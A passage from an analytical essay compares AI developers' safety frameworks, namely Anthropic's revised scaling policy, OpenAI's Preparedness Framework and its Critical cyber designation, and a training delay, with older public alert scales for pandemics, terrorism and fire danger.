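Anthropic's original policy had a strong action attached to it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures could not keep up. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with plans Anthropic intends to follow whatever its rivals do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone.

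Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them would make future cooperation harder, although he credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly. In a second post, he called the new version a plan of action, not a set of commitments. The research organisation GovAI was more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic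 applied the policy and how other companies reacted.

Anthropic gave up much of the benefit of agreeing on a threshold in advance. But a promise the company expected to break would have given outsiders false confidence, which could be worse than an openly weaker promise.

OpenAI has loosened its rules for similar reasons. Fortune reported that under the 2025 framework, OpenAI might release even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI also had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, a model came close to the Critical level.

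OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the measures it took, including isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the model and a pause in any Astra work that did not meet the new standards. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, while restricting its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group. The level therefore changed how OpenAI acted, though the company was still working out parts of its response when it needed them. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

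Anthropic's November determination has had less definite consequences. The policy lists plans for this threshold, such as ambitious security research and complete records of important AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of sabotage. When Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold, the policy also requires outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports and, under certain conditions, a delay. But the determination was a forecast about future models, and Anthropic had judged the day before that its newest released model did not cross the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

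At the end of November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed training its next model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports a delay of at least six weeks and the transfer of more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic and its main US rivals are only a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay was a substantial competitive sacrifice.

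The six-week delay shows that a developer can slow down without waiting for its competitors. But the policy has no rule linking the threshold to a delay of any particular length, so the delay is weak evidence that the threshold controls the company's behaviour. UK ministers likewise tightened and relaxed COVID-19 rules without following the alert level.

### Why the levels seldom come down

Anthropic's policy has no rule for lowering a level, and for CB-1 the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The missing rule is less of a fault than it was for the terrorism colours, because a trained model does not lose its abilities in the way that a storm or a terrorist threat can pass. People often find ways to get more out of the same model, for instance by connecting it to better tools.

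There are still good reasons to lower a level. A better test might show that a precautionary classification was wrong. Changes outside the model can also justify a lower level. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability refers to attacks on well-protected systems, so a model could fall below it if defenders repaired enough of the weaknesses it exploits. Unneeded safeguards can also hinder legitimate research, since a filter that blocks weapons research may block a biologist working on a vaccine.

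CB-2 compares a team using the model with a team in a world that has only the AI of 2023. This guards against one bad reason for lowering a level. If the comparison were with the best AI currently available, each new model might seem to add little, even as the total danger grew. If ten successive models each raised a team's chance of success by 20% over the one before, they would together raise it about sixfold.

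A precautionary classification could include a review date by which the developer must present new evidence or explain why it is keeping the level. Risk Reports already provide a regular occasion for this. Letting the level expire automatically would be riskier than it was for terrorism alerts, because the model would still have the same abilities afterward.

### Which failures carry over

The next table sorts the faults of older scales by how well the evidence from AI developers matches them.

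| Fault in an older scale | Closest case among AI developers | Strength of the parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging indicators, as in COVID-19 hospital data | Anthropic recognised a past acceleration only afterwards | Documented |
| Levels without distinct actions, as in WHO's six phases | OpenAI's Low and Medium | Documented |
| A missing hazard, as in hurricane categories | No cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy | Documented |
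| The same label with different meanings, as on Australia's old fire signs | "Critical" at OpenAI and at Google DeepMind | Different definitions documented; confusion only possible |
| A stuck level, as in US aviation | A precautionary level that nobody reviews | Possible |
| An open-ended top level, as in England's Tier 3 | Nothing above Critical | Possible |
| Levels that change every week, as in US counties | None, because capability rarely falls | Does not apply |
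| Public weariness with restrictions | None, because the public has little to do | Does not apply at present |

The open-ended top level could become the most serious of the possible faults. Australia and England each added a higher level only after the old top level proved inadequate. If a model well beyond Critical needed stronger controls than Astra, OpenAI would have to devise them after the model already existed. Anthropic's safety arguments are more flexible because a developer can demand stronger evidence without adding a new level. However, they make it harder to see when the standard has risen.

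The analogy is weakest on calibration. Australian researchers could check their fire ratings against real fires, but no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these thresholds are meant to prevent, so nobody can check whether the thresholds are in the right place. Three years without such an event is little evidence that the risk is low, because even if the risk had been 63% a year, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting through three years unharmed.

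Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because models have already broken into real systems. Developers could compare each model's level with what it did in real attacks, including failed ones. For biological weapons, they must rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments that measure how much a model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks.
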